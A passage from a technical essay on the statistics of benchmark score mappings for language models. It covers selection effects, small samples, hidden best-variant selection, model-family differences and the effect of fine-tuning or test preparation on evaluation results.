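r′ = [k(1 + r) − (1 − r)] / [k(1 + r) + (1 − r)]

Selecting models by their total score on two evaluations can turn a positive correlation between the evaluations negative. Suppose the two scores have equal variance and correlation r across all models, and selection reduces the variance of the total to a fraction k of its original value. The correlation among the selected models is negative when k is below (1 − r)/(1 + r). If r is 0.5, this threshold is one third, and k = 0.1 gives a correlation of −0.54. If the scores are also jointly normal, keeping fewer than about the top 44% of models by total score is enough to make the correlation negative.

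Selecting the top models by total is much less of a problem for benchmarks with a correlation of 0.9, since even the top 0.1% would still show a positive correlation. Keeping a band of models with similar totals can still reverse the correlation, because a band has no long upper tail to preserve the variation in totals. Keeping the middle 30% of models would turn a correlation of 0.9 slightly negative. Comparing only models with similar leaderboard averages has the same kind of effect.

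This is an example of collider bias, in which selecting cases by an outcome that two variables both affect creates a relation between those variables. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, illustrates it with two unrelated diseases that become negatively correlated among hospital patients.

In *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007) simulated several selection rules on 1,000 cases. Tests A and B correlated at 0.50, and each rule kept half the cases.

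| Selection rule | Correlation of A and B |
|---|---|
| No selection | 0.50 |
| Highest on A | 0.33 |
| Minimum score on A, then a minimum on B | 0.35 |
| Highest on A + B | 0.05 |
| Highest on 3A + B | 0.13 |
| Highest on A + B + D, where D is unrelated to both | 0.20 |

Requiring a minimum score on each test distorts the fitted relation far less than requiring a high sum, because a high score on one test can't make up for a low score on the other. Weighting the tests unequally or including more tests in the sum also reduces the distortion.

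Sackett and colleagues found a real case in admissions to medical and dental schools in Belgium. About 30% of candidates passed the entrance examination, which combined tests of science knowledge and cognitive ability with two other tests. Among 1,787 students who passed, the science and cognitive tests had a correlation of only 0.13. Correcting for selection on the combined score raised the correlation to 0.46, whereas the usual correction, which assumes selection on one test, would have raised it only to 0.16.

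The same problem could affect lists of AI models, because well-known models tend to have high overall scores. This might explain why MATH and MuSR scores correlate negatively in Sha and Zhao's curated subset but positively on the full leaderboard. If the 188 models in the subset had been the top 188 of 4,576 on the sum of those two scores, the formula would turn a correlation of 0.5 into about −0.43, compared with the observed −0.64. Selection on a total could explain the change of sign, but probably not its full size, especially as the leaderboard's average includes four other benchmarks.

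Sha and Zhao don't test this explanation, and nobody else appears to have published such a test for AI benchmarks. A simple test would be to take the top 188 models by leaderboard average, compute the correlation between MATH and MuSR among them, and compare it with the correlation in the curated subset.

### Relations among benchmarks at different levels of ability

Sha and Zhao also examined how the relations among the leaderboard's six benchmarks vary with overall performance. Their measure is effective dimensionality (ED), which estimates the number of independent directions in which models' scores vary. If λ₁ to λ₆ are the variances along the six principal components, the uncorrelated directions that together account for all the variation, then

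ED = (λ₁ + … + λ₆)² / (λ₁² + … + λ₆²)

ED is 1 when all the variation lies along one direction and 6 when it is spread equally over six directions. For benchmarks with equal variances, ED equals 6 / (1 + 5m), where m is the average squared correlation between them. An ED of 2.65 would then correspond to a typical absolute correlation of about 0.50, and an ED of 1.40 to one of about 0.81.

Sha and Zhao sorted all 4,576 models by composite score and computed ED in overlapping windows of 500 models. ED fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The fall became steadier when they gave each benchmark the same variance within each window, so the fall isn't merely a result of scores bunching near the maximum. Chance doesn't explain the rise either, because ED averaged 1.60 in the upper middle and 2.68 at the top in repeated samples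 of 300 models.

Their interpretation is more doubtful. They conclude that the scores of stronger models become more positively correlated, and that the rise at the top probably reflects developers' different approaches to training. But they cut the windows on the composite, so each window groups models with similar total scores. The variance of a total is the sum of the benchmarks' variances plus all the covariances between them, so when the total hardly varies, the covariances must add up to a negative number. ED depends only on squared correlations, so it is the same whether a correlation is positive or negative. A value of 1.40 may well mean that models with similar totals differ mainly in one strong trade-off, for instance between following instructions and solving problems.

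The rise at the top could have a similar explanation. Fewer models usually have extreme scores, so a window of 500 models there probably spans a wider range of totals, which would add a direction of variation. Sorting the models by something other than the six scores, such as model size, would avoid the problem. Until someone does this, the windows show that relations among benchmarks differ between slices of a leaderboard, but not that ability itself changes those relations.

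### Small samples

The effects described so far would remain with any number of models, but small samples also add random variation. Perlitz and colleagues drew random sets of models of different sizes and found that the standard deviation of τ between two benchmarks approached 0.25 in the smallest sets. For the LMSys Arena and MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, τ ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models.

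Perlitz and colleagues advise using at least 10 models, chosen at random from the full range of sizes, architectures and training methods. In their tests, this reduced the standard deviation of the agreement from 0.31 to 0.20. Also following their other recommendations, such as comparing a new benchmark with an average of several established ones, reduced it to 0.10. They also recommend reporting agreement for sets of 5, 10 and 20 adjacent models, since agreement across the full range indicates little about agreement among close competitors.

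Ten models is a low minimum. If 10 independent models give a Pearson correlation of 0.9, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.62 to 0.98. With 30 models, it runs from 0.80 to 0.95, and with 100, from 0.85 to 0.93. The intervals are wider if some of the models are related.

Researchers still work with samples of about this size, and sometimes smaller:

- *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of conversations in European languages, compares its ranking with four others using five models. The values of τ are 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.00, which its authors rightly call descriptive. Five models form only ten pairs, and two unrelated rankings would reach a τ of 0.60 or more about 12% of the time.
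- *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) follows the advice of Perlitz and colleagues and uses 15 models. Its authors put the standard error of a rank correlation near zero at 0.27. They consider this enough to tell strong agreement from little or none, which seems fair, but it would leave a correlation of 0.5 hard to distinguish from zero.
- Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, judge 15 benchmarks by their average τ with others in the same domain, using 11 models from four families. They call an average above 0.7 high and one from 0.4 to 0.7 moderate. MMLU-Pro gets 0.65. With 11 models there are 55 pairs, so one or two pairs in a different order per comparison would have moved it across the line.

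The models in *Benchmark²* also range from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Such a wide range should produce high agreement between most benchmarks, so a fixed threshold of 0.7 is easier to reach than it would be among similar models. Perlitz and colleagues recommend judging a benchmark's agreement against that of other benchmarks rather than against a fixed threshold.

Small samples can also hide differences between tasks. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, Sha and Zhao found that ED fell from 29 to 7 when they cut the sample from 153 models to 10. Ten models can differ from their average in at most nine independent directions, however varied the tasks are.

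### Publishing only the best variant

Developers often train several variants of a model, test them privately and publish only the best. The published score is then partly luck. The expected maximum of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is about 2 standard deviations above the mean. If a model gets half the questions right on a 1,000-question benchmark, its score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would score, on average, about 3 points above its true accuracy.

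Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so luck creates smaller differences between their scores. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). It would be about 2 points at a correlation of 0.56 and about 1 point at 0.9.

Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform where models compete for users' votes, then released the best one. In September 2026, *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* used that number as a reference point in an audit of the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The audit covered 394 claims that a model is better than the next-ranked model from a different provider. Even assuming that nobody had tested hidden variants, 391 of the claims lacked statistical support. The median gap between the two models' scores was only 0.17 standard errors.

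The audit then tests whether the other three claims would hold if the winner had been the best of 27 variants with correlations of at least 0.56. Two would not hold. The main method doesn't apply to the third, but a more cautious correction still supports it. Most differences between neighbours on that leaderboard are thus too small to interpret even without hidden selection, which affects only the few larger ones. The audit does not establish how many variants any developer tested.

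Hidden selection can also distort a score mapping. If a developer chooses a variant for its score on X and the published model is later run on Y, the part of the X score that came from luck does not carry over to Y. On a plot of Y against X, this moves the model's point to the right but not up. If all developers selected equally strongly, the whole curve would shift sideways. If only some did, their models would seem to underperform on Y, which would look like a lasting difference between model families.

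This selection can bias the regression line even though it uses only X scores, because whether a variant appears on the plot depends on its siblings' scores as well as its own. A variant with 70 points is published if its siblings got 65 but not if they got 75, so the published models with 70 points come disproportionately from weaker families.

Some evaluators disclose this kind of selection. For its capabilities index, Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as thinking effort, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This aim is reasonable, but a model tested at five settings on X and one on Y will have an advantage on X that is partly real and partly due to luck.

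*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* recommends that leaderboard operators ask developers how many candidates they tested and request a record showing that they fixed the set before seeing any results. It also suggests confirming the winner's score on independent data. For a score mapping, retesting the published models on fresh questions of the same kind as X would remove the part of their scores that came from luck, but not any real advantage on X, which a developer can also select for.

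## Differences between model families and base models

Two models with the same score on one evaluation can score very differently on another, because evaluations test different skills and model families have different strengths. Adding or dropping a family can therefore change the fitted curve, even in a large sample that covers the full range of ability.

### Two tests and two skills

Suppose a model's scores depend on two skills, knowledge (k) and reasoning (r), each on a scale from 0 to 100. Test X weights them equally. Test Y weights knowledge at 0.2 and reasoning at 0.8.

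| Model from | Knowledge | Reasoning | Score on X | Score on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 70 | 50 | 60 | 54 |
| Family B | 50 | 70 | 60 | 66 |

The two models tie on X but are 12 points apart on Y. To see what the difference depends on, let w be the weight of knowledge in X and v its weight in Y:

X = w · k + (1 − w) · r

Y = v · k + (1 − v) · r

Subtracting the first line from the second and rearranging gives

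Y = X + (v − w) · (k − r)

The last term is zero if the two tests have the same weights or if the model is equally good at both skills. Otherwise, the model's Y score depends on its mix of skills as well as its X score. If k − r is the same for every model in a family, the family's points lie on a line parallel to the lines of other families.

The slope can also differ between families. In a family whose models differ only in reasoning, each extra point of reasoning adds 0.5 to X and 0.8 to Y, so the slope is 1.6. In a family whose models differ only in knowledge, each extra point of knowledge adds 0.5 to X and 0.2 to Y, so the slope is 0.4. If a family's models lose half a point of reasoning for each point of knowledge they gain, X rises by 0.25 while Y falls by 0.2, and the slope is −0.8, even though more of either skill alone raises both scores.

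A third test can remove the difference between the families. Suppose test Z gives knowledge a weight of 0.8 and reasoning a weight of 0.2, so the model from family A scores 66 on it and the model from family B scores 54. Then

Y = 2X − Z

holds for every model, whatever its family. Families can thus follow different curves on a plot of Y against X and still obey one equation that uses more tests. The price is that doubling X also doubles any random error in it.

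The skills that real benchmarks test are often much more closely related than those in this example. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to MMLU's 14,042 questions. They estimated two abilities for each model, one for science and mathematics subjects and one for all other subjects. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, but using both predicted held-out answers better than using a single ability.

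At that correlation, the typical gap between a model's two abilities is about 0.26 standard deviations, or 4 points if scores have a standard deviation of 15. Science and mathematics make up 22% of MMLU's questions, so scores on a test of those subjects alone would typically differ from MMLU scores by about 3 points. That difference is small compared with the spread in a sample that runs from tiny models to ones with over 180 billion parameters. It matters more among similar models. If the spread in ability were a third as large and the scatter stayed the same, the correlation would be about 0.78.

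Paquin and Jain also found that picking the top 50 models by total MMLU score misses about 22% of the top 50 in science and mathematics. However, random groups of 19 subjects gave about the same figure, so the mismatch isn't specific to science and mathematics.

### Eight base models on one leaderboard

The correlation between two abilities doesn't show whether the gap between them varies by model family. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) compared families directly in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, using the 4,576 models and six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard has a column for the base model, but the entry is usually another fine-tuned model, so they worked out the original base model from each model's name, architecture and number of parameters. Excluding models for which the match was uncertain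 left 3,360.

They then ran a separate principal component analysis (PCA) on the scores of the derivatives of each of the eight most common base models, and kept the three components with the most variance. On the whole leaderboard, three components account for about 97% of the variance in the six benchmark scores.

Because the equation Y = 2X − Z holds for both families, their models all lie on the same flat plane when the three scores are plotted in three dimensions. Jin and colleagues in effect checked whether the eight base models share a similar subspace, with three dimensions inside a six-dimensional space. They measured the cosine distance between each pair of base models' subspaces, which is 0 when the two subspaces point in the same directions.

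Five base models nearly coincide: Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. (The last number in each name is the size in billions of parameters.) The other three base models lie far from these five.

| Distance from | The five base models | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five base models | 0.00–0.03 | | |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23–0.27 | | |
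| Mistral-7B | 0.31–0.36 | 0.05 | |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.28–0.33 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Under one common definition of the distance, 0.33 would mean that two of the three directions match and the third is at right angles. Some of the distances may be less meaningful because the third component for Gemma-2-9B explains only about 2% of the variance, which makes its direction uncertain. PCA also depends on which scores vary, so a base model whose derivatives nearly all fail MATH could have a different plane for that reason alone.

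Jin and colleagues first hypothesized that a few skills determine all six scores, through one set of weights that applies to every model. If three skills were enough, and all of them varied among the derivatives of each base model, every base model would have the same plane. These distances show that only five of the eight do, so the researchers assume invariance for only those five.

Sharing a plane is necessary for their hypothesis but doesn't prove it. When they modeled how the skills influence one another, the fit was best without Qwen2-7B, and they limit their causal conclusions to the remaining four base models. Even then, adding Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have nearly the same plane, changed what the first skill represented.

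Two base models can share a plane and still have different mappings between scores. Excluding mathematics specialists, instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B average 51% on BBH and 11% on MATH, while those of Qwen2.5-7B average 52% and 33%. The distance between these two base models is only 0.02, yet any single curve from BBH to MATH must miss at least one of the two MATH averages by about 11 points. PCA doesn't detect this difference because it subtracts each group's average scores before computing directions.

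The groups also don't match the usual boundaries between families. Qwen2.5-7B is much closer to Llama-3-8B, from a different developer, than to Qwen2.5-0.5B, from the same series. In a comparison of 20 base models, ten others are within 0.06 of Llama-3-8B, including Microsoft's Phi-3-14B and the older Llama-2-70B. The remaining nine are at least 0.17 away, including Llama-3-70B at 0.22. A researcher who groups models by developer could therefore combine base models that behave differently and separate ones that behave alike.

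The grouping depends on the benchmarks as well. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, which used six other benchmarks, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B had similar planes. The grouping may also reflect when the models were uploaded. When Jin and colleagues split the models by upload year instead, 2022 and 2023 were only 0.04 apart and 2024 and 2025 were indistinguishable, but the earlier two years were 0.26 to 0.34 from the later two. Different base models were popular in different years, so the effects of base model and upload year are hard to separate.

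Distance is also a poor guide to whether a fitted line will carry over to other models. A line fitted on the four base models to predict the general-ability factor from BBH explained 97% of the variance for Llama-2-7B, which is 0.22 to 0.26 from the four, but did slightly worse than guessing the average for Llama-3.2-1B. The line succeeded partly because BBH is one of the scores that make up the factor. Range restriction may partly explain the failure on Llama-3.2-1B, since a small offset can outweigh the variance among small models that all score poorly.

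### Questions that favour some families

Model families can differ on individual questions even when their total benchmark scores agree. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is easier for one group than for another group of equal overall ability. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for DIF among Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models, which they identified by name. They used answers to individual questions from MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BBH, HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage) and WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous word refers to). Each benchmark had answers from between 1,823 and 5,000 models.

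Their formula for the chance that model m answers question i correctly is

P(correct) = logistic(η_im + b_i + δ_if)

Here η_im is the contribution of the model's abilities, b_i is how easy the question is, and δ_if is the extra advantage or handicap of the model's family f on that question. They estimated these in two steps:

1. They estimated η without using family labels, from the patterns in which models get which questions right. They tried between 1 and 256 dimensions and chose the smallest number that predicted held-out answers about as well as the best one did, which came to between 8 and 128.
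2. They held η fixed and estimated b and δ, with a penalty that pulls δ towards zero where there is little data. The family effects on each question add up to zero, and the question's DIF is the gap between the most and least favoured families.

Selecting questions and measuring the result on the same models would exaggerate the effect, so Zheng and Yang divided the models into two halves, keeping all models uploaded by the same account in the same half. They used one half to find the questions with the least DIF, scored the other half's models on those questions, and then swapped the halves. Each selection kept half of the benchmark's questions and preserved its balance of subjects and difficulty. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random selections with the same number of questions and the same balance.

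Overall rankings changed little between the full benchmark and the low-DIF questions (Kendall's τ was between 0.90 and 0.95), but many near-ties changed order. The table covers pairs of models from different families and owners whose full-benchmark scores differ by at most one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF questions | Reversed on random questions (median) |
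|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

If 50% of pairs reversed, the order on the full benchmark would not help predict the order on the low-DIF questions, and MMLU-Pro's rate is close to that. Reversals are less common at larger gaps but still occur. Among MMLU-Pro pairs within five points of each other, 23.6% reversed, compared with 4.5% on random questions.

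On WinoGrande, removing the high-DIF questions disturbed the ranking no more than removing random ones. Families do differ on its questions, since the pattern of family effects in one half of the owners correlated at 0.47 with the pattern in the other half. But WinoGrande has only 1,267 questions, so dropping half of them at random already moves a score by about a point, enough to reverse many near-ties. The null result isn't completely firm, because leaving out the Mistral models produced an excess of 6.4 points over random removal.

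On the other four benchmarks, near-tied models from the same family also changed order about 10 percentage points more often than they did on random questions, so family differences don't explain all the reversals. For pairs from different families, this increase was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger, and that difference is the better estimate of the family effect.

The size of the excess also depends on how one estimates ability. When Zheng and Yang replaced their approximation with a direct fit of the ability model, the total excess fell from 16.9 to 7.5 points on BBH and from 24.4 to 9.2 on MMLU. They did not repeat the comparison with same-family pairs using the direct fit, so it is unclear how much of the smaller excess comes from model families.

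No family's score rose on every benchmark when high-DIF questions were removed. In one comparison using the same Gemma models, the average score rose by 2.0 points on MMLU but fell by 0.5 points on HellaSwag. Applying one fixed correction per family to all benchmarks would therefore not work.

The main limitation of any DIF analysis is that skills missing from the ability model can look like DIF. The models from families A and B have the same score on X, but a question that requires only reasoning is easier for the model from family B. If X were the only measure of ability, this question would show DIF, and adding reasoning as a second ability would remove the DIF.

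Zheng and Yang model many more than two dimensions but don't claim to have captured every skill. In five of their ten fits, the largest number of dimensions they allowed gave the best raw predictions, so there may well be more structure to find. They also tried to replace the low-DIF questions with others that call on the same estimated skills. With strict matching, suitable substitutes covered less than 0.3% of the low-DIF questions' weight on MMLU-Pro, BBH and MMLU, too little to separate family effects from skills. Two language models labelled 500 of the questions by content, but no type of content reliably explained the DIF.

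This distinction matters for reducing the error in a score mapping, but not for measuring it. A family that does two points better than expected is two points off the curve whatever the reason. But if the cause is a missing skill, adding a benchmark of that skill as a second predictor should reduce the error, as Z does in the example.

### Claudiness

The models in these comparisons are open-weight ones, mostly small. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar difference among leading models, including closed ones. It applies PCA to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, in four steps:

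1. Keep the benchmarks created in 2023 or later and the models with at least eight scores.
2. Where a model has scores at several reasoning settings, take the highest.
3. Put the scores on the logit scale and fill each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models.
4. Run PCA on the completed table.

The first component accounts for about half of the variance. All the weights that Epoch AI lists for it are positive and of similar size, between 0.19 and 0.30, so it resembles general capability. The second component contrasts two groups of benchmarks:

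| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work by AI agents | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual reasoning about physics | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

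The five models with the highest values on this component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest values are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o. Epoch AI so named the component "Claudiness". The analysis did not use the developers' names, which makes the split between them more convincing.

The first component explains half of the variance, while this much smaller one shares the other half with all the remaining components. Epoch AI calls the smaller component only borderline significant compared with components from random data of the same shape. Filling in missing scores adds uncertainty, because those scores are estimated from other models' results. The ten models also date from 2024 and 2025, and developers' priorities may have changed since.

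If the component is real, its effect on a score mapping depends on the pair of benchmarks. OSWorld and OSUniverse have nearly the same weight, so a model's Claudiness shifts both scores in the same direction and hardly changes the mapping between them. OSWorld and VideoMME have opposite weights, so a Claude model and an OpenAI model with equal VideoMME scores would tend to differ on OSWorld. A curve fitted mostly to OpenAI's models would then predict too low an OSWorld score for Claude.

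Epoch AI thinks this is because Anthropic has focused on agentic coding, in which a model programs by itself, and this focus did not bring exceptional results in advanced mathematics. It treats this as weak evidence that benchmark scores rise together partly because developers work on many skills at once, and less because one underlying ability drives them all. If so, a mapping between two benchmarks would partly depend on how developers have divided their effort, and could change when they divide it differently.

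### The size of family effects

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the variance in Open LLM Leaderboard scores comes from the benchmark and how much from the model's architecture, contributor and deployment. Architecture is grouped by type and generation. Contributor combines the account that submitted the model with whether the model and its base remain available. Deployment covers distinctions such as whether the model is a chat model or a merged one. The paper also estimates interactions, which are effects specific to a combination, such as one architecture doing unusually well on one benchmark.

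| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment | 1.9% |
| Interactions that don't involve the benchmark | 12.5% |
| Benchmark with deployment | 4.9% |
| Benchmark with contributor | 3.7% |
| Benchmark with architecture | 2.9% |
| Benchmark with two of the other sources | 3.3% |
| Remainder | 15.0% |

The benchmark effect is about five times as large as the contributor effect and ten times as large as the architecture effect. It mostly reflects differences in benchmark difficulty, which a score mapping accounts for automatically. An architecture that does equally well on every benchmark also does little to distort the mapping, because its models sit further along the same curve.

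Only the interactions with the benchmark can move a group of models off the curve. Together they account for 14.8% of the variance, or about a quarter of what remains after removing the benchmark effect. The interaction between benchmark and architecture is much smaller on its own. When the analysis also controls for model size, this interaction corresponds to a typical offset of about 3 points on a given benchmark.

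These figures probably overstate the problem for score mappings. Scores spread out more on some benchmarks than on others, so a strong group can gain 20 points on one and 5 on another while staying on the common curve. This counts as an interaction in the analysis, although a mapping with the right slope would account for it. Hardy and colleagues also warn that few models share the same combination of sources, so the estimates for individual complex interactions are unreliable.

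The contributor effect exceeded the architecture effect at every level of detail tested. With 54 broad model families and no interactions, architecture accounted for 9.2% of the variance and contributor for 13.8%. The contributor label reflects many things, including an account's preferred training data and methods, so it doesn't isolate a cause.

An apparent difference between base models may therefore come partly from who fine-tuned them. If a few prolific accounts produced most of the derivatives of Mistral-7B, for example, its distance from Llama-3-8B could partly reflect those accounts' methods. Zheng and Yang partly guard against this by dividing models by owner, so that an effect has to appear among different owners to count. Jin and colleagues' comparison has no such safeguard, but repeating it with a limit on the number of models per account would show how much of the distance between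 base models remains.

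## Fine-tuned specialists, test preparation and reasoning models

Some differences between model families come from training after pretraining. Two models built from the same base model can end up far apart on a plot of Y against X if their developers fine-tuned them for different purposes.

Suppose a line with slope b fits a sample of general-purpose models. Further training then changes one model's score on X by Δx and its score on Y by Δy. Its height above the line changes by

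Δy − b · Δx

If this is zero, the model has moved along the line and the old mapping still works. With a slope of 1, a model that gains 10 points on both evaluations stays on the line, while one that gains 10 points on Y alone ends up 10 points above it. Across a group of models, training can produce several patterns:

- In a constant shift, every model moves the same distance off the line, so the trained models lie on a parallel line. An indicator variable for the trained models corrects for this.
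- With a changed slope, the distance depends on the starting score. If training halves every model's error rate on Y, one model rises from 40 to 70 and another from 80 to 90, so the slope halves too.
- In a trade-off, more training raises one score and lowers the other. Versions of one model with different amounts of this training lie on a falling line, even if the line across different models rises.

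### Specialists in a subject or a language

Fine-tuning can greatly raise a model's score on one evaluation while barely changing its scores on others. KMed-31B is a medical model fine-tuned from Google's Gemma-4-31B. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports that the version that reasons before answering gained 27.68 points on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health questions graded by rubric, while its scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks changed by between −0.16 and +0.26 points. A curve fitted to general models would have predicted almost no gain on HealthBench Hard from such small changes in the other four scores.

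Models fine-tuned for one language can show a trade-off. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) compared 18 variants of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B: the original instruction-tuned model and 17 that they trained. The 17 differed in their starting model and in whether their training included Basque text, English instructions or Basque instructions. About 1,680 Basque speakers cast 12,890 votes, each choosing between two answers, and the researchers turned the votes into an arena score for each model.

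The average score on Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the arena score. The English average had a positive correlation that was not statistically significant, and the Spanish average had no correlation. Some individual English and Spanish benchmarks had large negative correlations, so the variants that Basque speakers preferred tended to do worse on them. However, a set of English questions about Basque culture correlated with the arena score about as well as the Basque version did, so the subject of the questions seems to have mattered more than the language in this case.

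The trade-off depended on the starting model. Variants that started from the instruction-tuned Llama improved in Basque but got worse in English and Spanish, while those that started from the base model improved in all three languages, though from a lower level. This looks more like forgetting than a fixed limit on how many languages a model can handle, since the instruction-tuned model had more English skill to lose.

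The sample also makes negative correlations more likely, because all 18 variants have the same size and lineage. Their general ability varies little, so most of the variation in their scores comes from the choice of training data. Adding larger models would probably raise the correlations. The 70-billion-parameter Llama averaged 68% on a set of Basque benchmarks without any of the extra training, compared with 62% for the best 8-billion-parameter variants.

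Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024), in *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, tested a much more varied sample of 35 Japanese, English and multilingual base models of many sizes on 19 benchmarks. Scores on matching English and Japanese tests had Pearson correlations of 0.91 for academic subjects, 0.94 for arithmetic and 0.98 for programming. The Japanese tests are translations of the English ones, and sharing questions could inflate the correlations, but the researchers calculate that the effect is negligible. The arithmetic scores, for example, have a standard error of about 3 points, compared with a standard deviation across models of about 25.

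Even in this sample, NIILC, a test with questions drawn from Japanese Wikipedia, correlated negatively with most English tasks. This may well be a case of Simpson's paradox. Saito and colleagues observe that larger models tend to score higher both among models trained mainly on English and among those trained mainly on Japanese. If this holds for both NIILC and the English tests, their correlation should be positive within each group, and the negative overall correlation must come from differences between the groups. For instance, the Japanese models trained from scratch were fairly small but competitive on most Japanese tests. The study doesn't report the correlations within each group, which would settle this.

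A principal component analysis separated general ability from an ability specific to Japanese, which covered knowledge of Japan and translation into Japanese. The Japanese component correlated at 0.78 with the log of the computing power used to train on Japanese text, but only at 0.16 with the same measure for English text. The same components appeared when the researchers kept only the 20 models trained from scratch. Adding the amount of Japanese training as a second predictor could therefore greatly improve a mapping from English scores to NIILC.

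### Whether a tuned model's score means the same thing

Specialisation also affects what a benchmark's total score represents. MMLU has 14,042 questions, including 1,763 on law and 303 on chemistry. If fine-tuning raises a model's accuracy in law by 20 points and changes nothing else, its MMLU score rises by 2.5 points. The same improvement in chemistry raises it by 0.4 points.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use MMLU to argue that benchmarks may not measure the same ability in different models. Tuning a model on legal questions raises its total score, but they consider it absurd to say that this increases its general intelligence. They think the missing property is measurement invariance, which requires models with equal underlying ability to have the same distribution of scores, whichever group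 they belong to. They conclude that nobody can assume this for MMLU when developers have tuned models to different degrees on different data.

The argument is sound, but Sühr and colleagues don't show how large the problem is, because they don't test invariance between groups of models on MMLU. In the law example, the total moves by only 2.5 points. The error would be much larger on a narrower benchmark. If Y consisted only of legal questions, the specialist would gain 20 points on Y and 2.5 on X, putting it 17.5 points above a line with a slope of 1. Sühr and colleagues also accept MMLU as a way of ranking models, and object only to reading the score as a measurement of something like intelligence.

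### Training on the test task

Developers can also prepare a model for a type of test without making it a specialist in any subject. They may, for example, add exam-style questions to the pretraining data or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark results. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task. It differs from contamination, in which the training data includes the test's own questions. The researchers regard training on the test task as legitimate or at least unavoidable.

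They compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They fitted

accuracy = chance + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N

where C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the level below which models only guess, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal computing power. It was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the difference between newer and older models was about half a point on both tests and no longer statistically significant. They treated each model family as one cluster when calculating significance.

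Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, they fine-tuned some copies of the older models, which then outscored the untouched copies by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had. In the second, they changed the format of the questions. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when each model was scored by which answer it rated the most likely continuation of the text, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the questions listed the options as in MMLU. On MMLU, their advantage disappeared when the options were no longer listed. This suggests that newer models had improved more at taking multiple-choice tests than in knowledge. It doesn't prove how they improved, because the pretraining data of most recent models is secret.

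At equal computing power, the newer models scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K than the older models. If the older models' line for predicting GSM8K from MMLU has slope b, the newer models are 19.1 − 7.3b points above it. This is 11.8 points for a slope of 1 and 4.5 for a slope of 2.

The formula assumes a constant shift for all newer models, which is probably too simple. Some older models that had scored no better than guessing made double-digit gains after tuning, while newer ones gained little. A model's gain depended on how much preparation it already had and on whether it was large enough to benefit.

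### Train-before-test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same preparation before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 tuned models, then scored both the tuned and the original models on the test questions.

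| Measure | Direct evaluation | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average τ between NQ-Open (factual questions) and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| τ between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variance on the first principal component, all models | 70% | 86% |
| The same, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

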